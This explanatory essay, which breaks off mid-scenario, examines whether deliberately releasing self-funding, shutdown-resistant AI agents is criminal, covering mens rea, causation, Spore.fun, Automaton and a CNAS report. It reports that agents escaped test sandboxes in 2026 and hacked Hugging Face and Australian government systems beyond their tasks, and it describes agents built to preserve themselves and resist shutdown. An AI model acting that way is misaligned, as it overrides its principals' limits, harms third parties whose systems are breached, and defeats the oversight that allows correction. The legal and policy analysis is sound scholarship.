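# Deliberately Releasing AI Agents That No One Can Shut Down: Crime and Moral Wrong

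## The acts in question and what makes an act a crime

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, sending messages and buying services. Normally, someone pays for the computers an agent runs on and can stop it. A self-sovereign agent pays for and maintains its own operation without depending on any person.

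In September 2026 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reported in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that he had met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. A swarm is a group of agents that work together toward a shared goal. According to Ball, some of these people see the release as a kind of performance art, while others believe, fanatically in his view, that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe. Ball thinks there is a chance that such acts "will one day be considered crimes, or at least grave sins". He named nobody, so outsiders cannot judge how advanced the plans are.

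Whether such a release is already a crime depends on exactly what the person does, what kind of agent is involved, existing statutes, and very old ideas about what makes a person punishable.

### What counts as self-sovereign

Ball takes the term from the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent by four properties:

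- Operational independence: it performs tasks, such as running programs and dealing with online services, without a human overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to sustain itself, with no fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different computer systems, so that no single party can easily shut it down alone.
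- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep working when conditions change.

Two of the properties have rough tests. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs, $\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$, where the costs include running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and transaction fees, and redoing failed work. It persists when new copies start up faster than anyone can take old ones down, $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an agent that covers its costs but runs on a single rented server stops running when the owner shuts that server down, however much money the agent has.

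Persistence in this sense is weaker than "no one can shut it down" suggests. Qu and colleagues require only that it be practically difficult for any single actor to shut the agent down. Cloud companies and police forces in several countries might still be able to do so together, as they sometimes do with networks of hijacked computers.

Whether an agent is self-sovereign is a separate question from whether it is rogue. A rogue agent acts outside what its makers or users authorised, whether or not anyone can still shut it down. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were rogue, because no human had approved the break-in, but they were not self-sovereign. Their weights, the numbers that make up a model, never left OpenAI's machines, and as Hyperdimensional points out, somebody could in the end have shut them down. An agent could also be self-sovereign without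 being rogue. For example, it might translate documents for pay, rent its own servers with the fees, keep to the law and do exactly what its maker set it up to do, even though nobody could easily stop it.

Suppose a programmer, Nora, gives an agent some starting money, a cryptocurrency wallet and a single instruction to keep itself running. She starts it and destroys her own passwords. This agent can hardly disobey Nora, because she ruled nothing out. Stealing to pay for next month's servers fits her instruction as well as honest work does. The usual picture of rogue AI as a machine that disobeys therefore fits deliberate release poorly.

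### Four acts

The four acts in question are designing an AI agent to resist shutdown, publishing the means of making such an agent, releasing one, and supplying one with money or computing power once it is running. In each case, similar conduct can be innocent if it is part of a laboratory test or happens by accident.

Designing means building in resistance to shutdown, for instance by writing code that copies the agent to new hosts. A safety laboratory may write the same code to test whether a model can copy itself, on a closed network whose machines the staff can wipe. Resistance can also appear without anyone designing it. Ball argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-running objective may find it rational to protect its access to money, computers and copies of itself, because losing them would hinder that objective. If a company trains an agent to keep accounts and then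 finds it hiding backups of itself, the resistance is accidental.

Publishing means posting code, instructions or model weights where strangers can use them. It differs from release because someone else still has to decide to start an agent. Researchers who share a kit with a few named colleagues under an agreement are still testing, and if thieves steal a company's files and post them, the company's part in it counts as an accident. The boundaries are hard to draw because nearly every component has ordinary uses. Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary pieces (wallets, cloud deployment, agents that earn money, automated updating) already exist, and to analyse the risk, their own paper describes how the pieces would fit together.

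Release means deliberately setting an agent running in a way that gives up the power to stop it. A trial on the open internet with a spending cap and a working off switch is not a release. The OpenAI break-in was not a release either, because OpenAI meant to keep control and lost it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*, the break-in began as a test inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no route to the internet. An agent that is deliberately released does not need to escape. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026, although AI systems had by then broken out of test environments and into other people's systems.

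How the releaser sets up the money affects whether she keeps any control over the agent. If all the copies share one wallet with her, she can cut off their money by withdrawing the funds. If each copy holds its own wallet, she gives up both control and income. Qu and colleagues also describe a middle arrangement, in which each copy keeps what it needs and passes part of its surplus back to its maker. Nora could then profit from an agent that she cannot stop.

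Supplying means providing anything that keeps the agent running after its release, such as donations to its wallet, rented servers or free hosting. A research team that pays for a fixed week of computing time on machines it controls is running a test, not supplying an agent. A cloud company that rents to the agent unknowingly, or a customer who hires it thinking it is a human freelancer, supplies it by accident.

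### The act and the state of mind

Most crimes have two parts, a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* or the mental element. The prosecution has to prove both beyond reasonable doubt.

Nora's act was starting the agent and throwing away the keys. Her later failure to stop it matters less, because the law punishes a failure to act only where the person had a duty to act. People who create a danger can have such a duty. In *R v Miller* (1983) the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who woke to find that his cigarette had set his mattress smouldering and moved to another room without putting it out. Nora might have had a duty to use an off switch if she had kept one, but she destroyed it, so the case against her has to rest on the launch.

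For the mental element, many American states follow the Model Penal Code, a model statute written for legislatures to copy. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists its four grades from most to least culpable. A person acts purposely if causing the result is her conscious aim, and knowingly if she is practically certain that it will follow. She acts recklessly if she consciously takes a substantial and unjustified risk of it, and negligently if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. LawShelf, a site that teaches law, illustrates the difference between the top two grades with a woman who bombs an airliner to kill two of its passengers. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight people on board knowingly. New Jersey's criminal code, as reproduced in Justia's *General requirements of culpability* (2022), requires one of the four grades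 for each material element of an offence. So if Nora is charged over a theft or a death, the prosecutor must prove her state of mind about the theft or death itself, and proof that she meant to start the agent is not enough.

Nora's purpose is to keep the agent running, which is not a crime. Suppose that it later steals. She did not want the theft and was probably not certain it would happen. That leaves recklessness, which depends on what risks she was aware of when she released the agent. Warnings of this risk are easy to find. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to commit or assist crime, because crime sometimes pays well, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent launched for harmless ends may drift into illegal work if the returns are better. If Nora had read either, a prosecutor could use her browsing history as evidence that she knew of the risk.

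The law would probably treat Ball's two motives differently here. An artist who releases a swarm because the danger is the point of the piece knowingly takes a risk. Somebody who sincerely believes that mathematics cannot hurt anyone is not consciously taking a risk, however foolish the belief, and may be guilty of negligence at most, which is enough for few serious crimes. A prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, which applies to people who deliberately avoid learning the facts, but a zealot who has heard the warnings and rejected them has not done that.

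American prosecutors have rarely proved recklessness against the makers of dangerous technology. The lawyers Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht review the main cases in *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI that Just Security published in January 2026. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew the tank was flawed and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

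In a contrasting case, Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building, ignored about thirty incidents and repeated advice to muzzle them, and admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The dogs killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court held that this kind of murder requires only awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. Geltzer and Habenicht conclude that an AI developer's awareness of general risks is unlikely to be enough for a conviction. They think it would probably take something like repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm.

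Nora does not fit clearly on either side of that line. Her case has no record of thirty earlier incidents, only forecasts about agents of this type. But recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. Ford and Uber could point to useful products and some effort at safety, while an agent whose only task is to continue existing offers little benefit to justify the risk. I expect a prosecutor would find it harder to prove that Nora was aware of the risk than that the risk was unjustified.

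### Linking the act to the harm

If a crime requires a result, such as a death, the prosecution must also show that the defendant caused it. Suppose Nora's agent runs short of money and hijacks a hospital's servers to run copies of itself. The hospital loses access to its records, and a patient dies.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, divides causation into two steps. The first is that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and the second is that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. Nora's launch passes the "but for" step if investigators can trace the hijacking to her agent. That may be hard because, as Qu and colleagues point out, after an agent has copied and altered itself many times, its behaviour may bear little relation to the original design.

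The Law Commission illustrates the question of foreseeability with a hypothetical household robot that has been well tested but injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers could say that they never foresaw the injury. In negligence law, though, even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and nobody needs to have foreseen the exact mechanism. The Commission writes that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Nora could hardly claim to be surprised that an agent with one goal and no limits took someone else's computing power.

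Her better argument is that there was an intervening act, a later free act by another agent that may break the link between the first act and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had handed a syringe of heroin to another adult, because the other man freely chose to inject himself. If a gang captures Nora's agent and turns it on the hospital, the gang's choice may likewise break the link. It is unsettled whether the agent's own "choice" could do so, though the Law Commission accepts that defendants might argue it. One objection is that an AI system has no legal personality, so no court can try it in Nora's place. Another is that Knoller was convicted even though her dogs also acted without orders.

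### Attempt and complicity

Suppose instead that the police reach Nora a minute before the launch. The law of attempt punishes people who come close enough to committing a crime, but generally only if they intended to commit it. Nora intends only for her agent to run. The police could charge her with attempt if a legislature had made release itself a crime. Otherwise she is not attempting a crime, and they have little to charge her with.

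Complicity covers people who help someone else commit a crime, so it matters most for publishers and suppliers. American law usually requires an affirmative act of help and the purpose that the crime succeed. The Just Security guide compares two prosecutions to show how much purpose matters. Managers of the website Backpage had staff rewrite prostitution advertisements to disguise them, and jury verdicts and guilty pleas led to five convictions under a statute with a similar intent requirement. FedEx, according to the indictment, kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. It gave those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A department official, Matthew Galeotti, told an industry audience in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

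Prosecutors may yet test that limit. In May, *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reported that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over allegations that the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University had consulted ChatGPT beforehand.

A person who posts Nora's code for general use, or sends her agent money out of curiosity, looks more like FedEx than Backpage. Suppliers also benefit from the rule that an accomplice must help someone else commit a crime, because Nora's agent legally cannot commit one. The Florida case does not have this gap, since the accused there is a human being. A donor who pays the agent to bring about a theft might count as the thief himself, since courts have long treated people who act through a child or an unwitting messenger as the real offenders. It is much harder to hold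 a donor liable if he merely does not care what the agent does.

### Crimes that need no harm

Two kinds of offence avoid the trouble with causation. An endangerment offence, such as drunk driving, is committed by creating a danger, even if no harm follows. The Model Penal Code has a general version, which covers anyone who recklessly puts another person in danger of death or serious injury. England has only specific ones, such as endangering an aircraft. Under the general version, Nora could be guilty from the moment she launched the agent, and the prosecution would not need to prove that it caused a patient's death. The prosecution would still have to prove a danger of death or serious injury, which an agent that seems more likely to steal money than to injure anyone may not present.

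A tool offence is a crime of making, supplying or possessing a thing intended for wrongdoing, such as a burglar's lock picks. It can apply to designers and publishers before anything runs. But locksmiths own lock picks too, so the offence depends on intention. Nora does not intend burglary, and her wallet, cloud scripts and language model are all things that honest programmers use every day.

A legislature could close these gaps with a new offence, but only for future acts. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid punishing acts that were lawful when done. If Nora releases her agent this year and a ban takes effect next year, the ban won't cover the release. A late ban on most dangerous activities still applies to anyone who continues them, but Nora's release would already be complete. A new law could punish her for sending the agent money after the ban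 takes effect, but it could not sensibly punish her for failing to stop an agent she cannot stop.

### Civil liability

A hospital may be able to sue Nora even if she is not convicted. Civil liability leads to compensation, not punishment, and the claimant usually has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities. In negligence, the hospital would have to show that Nora owed it a duty of care and caused the damage by breaking that duty. It would not have to show that she was aware of any risk, so a sincere belief that the agent was harmless mathematics would not protect her as it would against a charge of recklessness.

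Strict liability goes further and requires no proof of fault. Criminal law uses it rarely, mostly for minor regulatory offences. Civil law uses it for defective products and some unusually dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. English courts have since confined the rule to damage to land, which limits its use for an escaped AI agent. Product liability may fit some releases better, although an agent that was never sold is less obviously a product. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

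Even if the hospital wins, Nora may be anonymous or unable to pay. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest allowing an agent's own funds to be seized, while still holding liable the people who materially enable or benefit from the agent. A court would also ordinarily order a defendant to stop the harmful activity, but Nora could not obey that order because she cannot shut the agent down.

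## Agents already built so that their makers cannot stop them

Nora is fictional, but developers have already launched agents that they or their admirers described as free of human control. Three examples are Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton, which differ greatly in how much control their makers actually gave up.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own account on the social network X. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey set it up as a performance art experiment. Hu and Rong (2026) recount in *Sovereign Agents* that it asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Supporters then launched a joke cryptocurrency around it called GOAT, whose total value reached $1 billion at its speculative peak.

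Truth Terminal was not released from its maker's control. Hu and Rong describe the chatbot as running its account autonomously, but Ayrey says he vetted its posts before they went out and controlled its wallet. If a post had defrauded somebody, prosecutors could have asked Ayrey, who approved it, what he knew. X could have closed the account at any time. The Bitcoin the chatbot received was a gift, not earnings.

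### Spore.fun

Spore.fun launched in 2024 as an experiment in evolving AI agents. Each agent starts by issuing its own cryptocurrency token, and people who buy the token fund the agent's operation. Successful agents can create new ones. According to Hu and Rong, even the original developers cannot terminate a running agent or access the private keys that control its money.

If that is right, Spore.fun's makers have already carried out releases, on a small scale and with weak agents.

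*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) summarises an earlier study of the project, which found that some agents survived and others died out under market pressure, that some exploited quirks of the platform, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another. Exposure to social media alone made the agents' ideologies diverge. Someone who releases an agent that can reproduce therefore cannot answer a charge of recklessness by citing the first agent's good behaviour as proof that the risk was small, because later agents may not resemble it.

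### Automaton and Buterin's objection

In February 2026 Conway Research, a company founded by Sigil Wen, launched Automaton. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* reports that the developers claimed to have made an AI that could secure the resources for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. Each agent had a cryptocurrency wallet and stopped running if it could not earn enough to pay for its own computing. Wen presented the project as the start of a new kind of web whose main users would be AI agents.

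Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Automaton on X. He argued that lengthening the distance between an AI's actions and the human feedback that corrects them is bad for the world. He thought that with today's systems this produces a lot of worthless output, and that with systems powerful enough to be dangerous it would raise the risk of irreversible harm to humanity. He also denied that Automaton was self-sovereign, since it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

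Buterin was right that Automaton was dependent. The company supplying its model could refuse to serve it, and it bought its servers through Conway's own cloud service. Automaton was therefore far easier to stop than its publicity implied, and it is doubtful that its launch counts as a release. Buterin's worry about danger applies better to a successor that runs on a model nobody can withdraw.

If Wen or anyone else later released a more capable version and it did serious damage, prosecutors could still use the exchange to show that a prominent figure in the same field had publicly warned the makers. But Buterin's warning was about AI in general, and the Just Security guide suggests that a conviction would probably require credible warnings of something much more specific.

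### Why an agent may be beyond its deployer's reach

Hu and Rong start by asking who can step in when an agent has to be stopped. If the agent runs on an ordinary cloud server, the cloud company can. Decentralised infrastructure takes that power away from any single party in three main ways.

- Sealed hardware: some computer chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. If the agent's keys exist only there, the person who launched it cannot take them back.
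- Scattered computing: the agent can hire machines from many independent operators, so that no one operator's refusal ends it.
- Fixed code: nobody can change a program stored on a blockchain, the author included, unless the author built in a way to do so.

Hu and Rong call the combined resistance "infrastructural hardness" and treat it as a matter of degree. It has little to do with intelligence. A simple program that follows fixed rules may be nearly impossible to stop, while a brilliant agent on a rented server is easy to stop. Resistance can also cover only part of what an agent does. Freysa, an AI that guarded a prize fund in a public game, controlled only whether to pay out, and humans could change its decision only by persuading it.

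No agent is completely immune to outside intervention. In 2016, after an attacker began draining The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, the community stopped the theft by changing the entire network, over the objections of some members. Hu and Fangting list weaker measures: trading websites can delist an agent's tokens, companies that issue dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can freeze its holdings, and data services can refuse to deal with it. They compare these measures to quarantining an animal that one cannot kill.

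Hu and Fangting point out that such an agent only freezes when it runs out of money, and that anyone can restart it by adding funds to its wallet, even decades later.

### Who made a choice?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully foresee what they will do. Hu and Rong think decentralised agents make the problem worse, because they undermine earlier writers' assumption that somebody could switch the machine off.

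They go through the infrastructure layer by layer and find that each party has a reason not to answer for what happens above it. Cable companies carry traffic without regard to its content. The computers that maintain a blockchain process every valid transaction, and their operators lose money if they refuse. People who rent out machines cannot see what runs in the sealed part of the chip, and chipmakers have designed the chips so that even they cannot access that part. The agent itself is not a legal person. They write that accountability "systematically evaporates" through the layers. Hu and Fangting add that responsibility is also spread among token holders.

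The argument is persuasive about who can stop the agent, but much less so about who is to blame for it. Someone who pushes a boulder off a cliff is still to blame for pushing it, even though they can no longer stop it. Blame depends on what people chose and what they knew when they chose it, and the parties seem to differ greatly on both.

The releaser made the most important choices. She picked the agent's goal, gave it money, put it on infrastructure that resists shutdown, and chose when to start it. Nothing in the layers below forced her to do any of this. Hu and Rong partly concede this. They warn that regulators might identify and punish the people who launched an agent and still be unable to stop it, which assumes that there is someone to punish. They also suggest that the philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea of "moral entanglement" may be useful here. On this view, people can be answerable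 for what follows from something they started, even if they don't control it day to day.

The case against designers who never launch an agent is weaker, but they are still open to blame. A programmer who removes the off switch and advertises its absence has made a choice about unstoppable agents, unlike one who writes a general payment tool. Spore.fun's developers built their system specifically for unstoppable agents, so they can hardly call the lack of control a side effect.

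Hardware makers have the best excuse, because sealed chips protect medical records and bank data, and manufacturers sell them by the million without knowing about any particular agent. There is little reason to blame a manufacturer merely because one of its chips ended up running an agent like Nora's.

The networks that match agents with computing power are harder to judge. A single operator who rents out a machine cannot see the program inside, but the people who write the network's rules decided to accept programs nobody has inspected. Hu and Rong say that the current systems reflect "a particular set of design choices, not a technical necessity". The same sealed chips can prove which program they are running, so a network could, in principle, accept only programs that some agreed body is able to halt. Its designers would object that governments could abuse this power. That is a serious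 reason, but designers who give it have considered the matter and made a choice.

Token holders also make a choice, though a small one. They know roughly what their money is for, because the agent's independence is the selling point, but each contributes very little and most want only to resell at a profit. Their position is worse if they keep buying after the agent has become known for theft. Even then, the rules on complicity would rarely apply to them, because they do not act in order to bring about the thefts. Someone who restarts a frozen agent is in a different position, because restarting it is close to releasing it himself.

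No one is responsible for an agent if the person who launched it has died, or controlled it for years and then lost her keys by accident. Hu and Fangting compare such an agent to a feral animal. The law holds owners responsible for their animals but holds no one responsible for feral ones, so it punishes abandonment to keep owners from escaping responsibility that way. Their proposed remedy is an openly fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then show how it could fail. In the final round of their scenario, the agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the identity checks and in effect inherits itself, which leaves "a defendant-shaped hole", with no person to hold responsible.

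This gap in responsibility exists only if investigators look for a culprit at the time of the later crime. Someone launched the agent earlier, and if that person is alive, they can still be judged for that choice. The comparison with abandoned animals supports a law against release better than it supports the idea that nobody is responsible, because an abandonment offence punishes the owner for letting the animal go, whatever it does afterwards.

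Civil law has moved in the same direction. Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* describes a California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from answering liability claims by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Someone sued in California for releasing an agent could not use that defence, but the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

### The "Sovereign Agents" report

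In early November 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Ben Hayum, also called *Sovereign Agents*, that treats such agents as a national security problem.

Hayum defines sovereign agents as agents that aim to secure their own survival independently of human oversight. To survive, such an agent would acquire computing power, copy itself across networks and resist shutdown. He distinguishes them from "persistent agents", his term for the agents that escaped while working on a task during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the summer of 2026.

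Hayum's definition of "sovereign" is narrower than Hu and Rong's. They would call an agent sovereign if nobody could stop it, whether or not it "wanted" to survive. Hayum's definition also differs from the one in Qu and colleagues' paper, which depends on what an agent can do, whatever its aims.

According to Digi24's summary of the report, an agent could become sovereign if somebody tells it to survive, as Nora did, if somebody gives it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or if the agent concludes that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission. Only the first case requires an intention to create a self-preserving agent, so a law aimed at that intention would miss people who create one by setting an endless task.

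Hayum cites the Conway platform as evidence of how close such agents are. He accepts that agents had limited abilities when Conway launched but says they have advanced considerably since. Conway is weak evidence by itself, because it rests largely on the developers' claims, which Buterin had good grounds for disputing. The general progress of agents is stronger evidence, although it does not show that any particular agent can support itself.

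Hayum's eight recommendations include testing for sovereign behaviour in secure environments, setting up a joint group of government and industry, and passing laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. Stronger checks would make it harder for an agent to buy what it needs, whoever launched it. He also wants the United States to lead international efforts to limit the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This would affect the publishers of these models, most of whom have no interest in sovereign agents.

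The report also calls for liability for the harm that sovereign agents cause. Digi24 says this would apply to those who put the agents into circulation, while Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* includes those who develop them. A designer who leaves the launch to someone else could therefore be liable under Novosti's description but not Digi24's. Neither account mentions a criminal penalty. Liability for harm also leaves a gap, because nobody has a claim until an unstoppable agent hurts someone.

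### How far the projects fall short

None of the three projects has been shown to meet all four conditions in Qu and colleagues' definition. Truth Terminal operated on a single company's website, and a human approved its posts. Automaton was meant to pay its own running costs and copy itself, but a few suppliers could have shut it down by withdrawing their services. Spore.fun comes closest to resisting shutdown, but its agents depend on speculators buying their tokens, an income so unreliable that some agents have died out. There is also no good evidence that its agents can copy themselves faster than a determined group of companies and governments could take them down.

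ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues, much as Qu and colleagues do, that the necessary parts already exist and now only need to be bought, with no further research. The parts probably do exist, but that doesn't mean the assembled agent would earn enough to cover its costs. The main obstacle is now the agent's earning power, which better models would improve without further work by the person who wants to release the agent. ITWeb's argument also undercuts the idea that nobody is responsible, since a person must approve every purchase.

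No regulator or prosecutor appears to have acted publicly against Truth Terminal, Spore.fun or Automaton over their agents' independence. ITWeb writes that no regulation in force addresses an agent that funds itself and replicates. That gap and the absence of any well-known victim would help to explain the inaction. The lack of cases is poor evidence that such launches are lawful, because the authorities have not yet had to decide how to respond when such an agent causes serious harm.

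## The OpenAI break-in of 2026 and the limits of existing criminal law

In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into other people's computers, and American officials had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. By early December no prosecutor appeared to have charged anybody. Lawyers explained the lack of charges mostly by what the companies had intended, and the same reasoning would protect some people who deliberately release an agent but not others.

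### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says it had left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous attacks, to measure their full ability. The agents escaped their sandbox, worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, probably held the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part, as cited in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

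Hugging Face caught the intruders without knowing whose they were and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His company worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry.

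Other companies checked their own records. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a model that reached the internet and hacked another company, and Google later made a similar disclosure.

An earlier case came to light only in September. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* describes how, on June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on healthcare met obstacles and broke into an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. It also got into three other government systems. The Medicare service held only aggregate figures, not individual medical claims. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government.

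The Australian case did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more worrying for anyone thinking of releasing an agent, because nobody had told the Australian agent to hack anything. In the July test, as KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to "leave the building".

### Why lawyers doubted that a prosecution would succeed

The obvious charge was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advised that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would certainly have committed a crime under the Act.

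In *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, Sacharoff describes the basic CFAA offence as a kind of trespass that requires intentional access and a lack of authorisation. He criticises courts and scholars for focusing on authorisation and neglecting the mental element. In the Hugging Face case, the company plainly had not authorised the agents' access, but it is harder to identify a person who intended it.

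Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, saw no sign that OpenAI or the other companies had directed their agents into anyone's network. He told the Associated Press that calling the companies' conduct intentional would be "a pretty big stretch" and that a court would find it hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Los Angeles Times).

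Some of the agents seem to have recognised what they were doing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a legal complaint that cites METR as saying some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence against the employee and perhaps against the employer, since American law holds a company responsible for crimes its staff commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. But an agent is not an employee, and the existing rule does not attribute its knowledge to the company.

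The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how its conduct differed from that of Robert Morris, whose experimental worm spread across the early internet in 1988. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. Morris's intent to enter was enough to convict him, although he had not meant to crash the computers.

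A case before the federal appeals court in California may clarify how the CFAA applies to agents, but probably not how it treats intent. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes the dispute, in which Amazon objects to an agent from the AI company Perplexity that shops on Amazon's site for customers. Perplexity wants its agent to visit Amazon, so the judges can decide whether the visits are authorised without asking whether anyone intended them.

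### Recklessness

Lawyers also disagreed about whether recklessness could support a criminal case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought such a case was unlikely to succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he said the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, meaning they would have to "be substantially certain the crime would occur and build or prompt the system anyway".

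That is a demanding definition of recklessness, close to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge, and hardly any developer would count as reckless under it. The Code's own standard for recklessness is lower and would be much easier for prosecutors to meet.

Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that had been "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent got loose and caused substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

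There is some evidence that OpenAI was reckless. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points out that the paper introducing the test had an OpenAI co-author and came out two months before the break-in. The paper warned that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. One OpenAI model captured 210 targets, but only 120 counted because it had reached the other 90 by another route. This shows that OpenAI could expect its agents to take shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence that anyone expected them to attack another company.

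The complaint that Bot Mutiny quotes makes a more damaging allegation. It alleges that the agents took control of an internal OpenAI system on June 26, and that OpenAI took the system offline on July 5 but resumed testing two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. If this is true, OpenAI had a specific warning about these agents. Prosecutors would still need an offence that requires only recklessness, and Zweiback did not say which one he had in mind.

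### What officials did

In September Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should concentrate on people who create models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the authorities could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal later took and changed. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". By late September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of the break-ins.

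Patel was talking about how to spend limited resources, not about what the law forbids. Even so, his test would leave out most of the people Dean Ball described, because the artists and the believers don't intend to commit a crime.

The states moved faster, using civil law. Fifteen of them demanded answers from OpenAI. On September 29, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena (a legal demand for information) covering the Hugging Face incident and others. His office announced it the next day in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had already strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

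Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

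California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is very little for OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests its models, and those demands probably matter more.

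The suit could also help a later prosecutor. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, thinks the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Internal messages could show what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which is the hardest part of a criminal case to prove from outside the company.

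### Three people release the same agent

Suppose Max, Irene and Paul each release a copy of the same agent, destroy their passwords and leave the copy to pay for its own servers.

- Max orders it to take over other people's computers whenever it runs short of money.
- Irene gives no such order and would prefer it to earn an honest living. But in her trials it broke into other machines nearly every time its money ran out, and she expects the money to run out within weeks.
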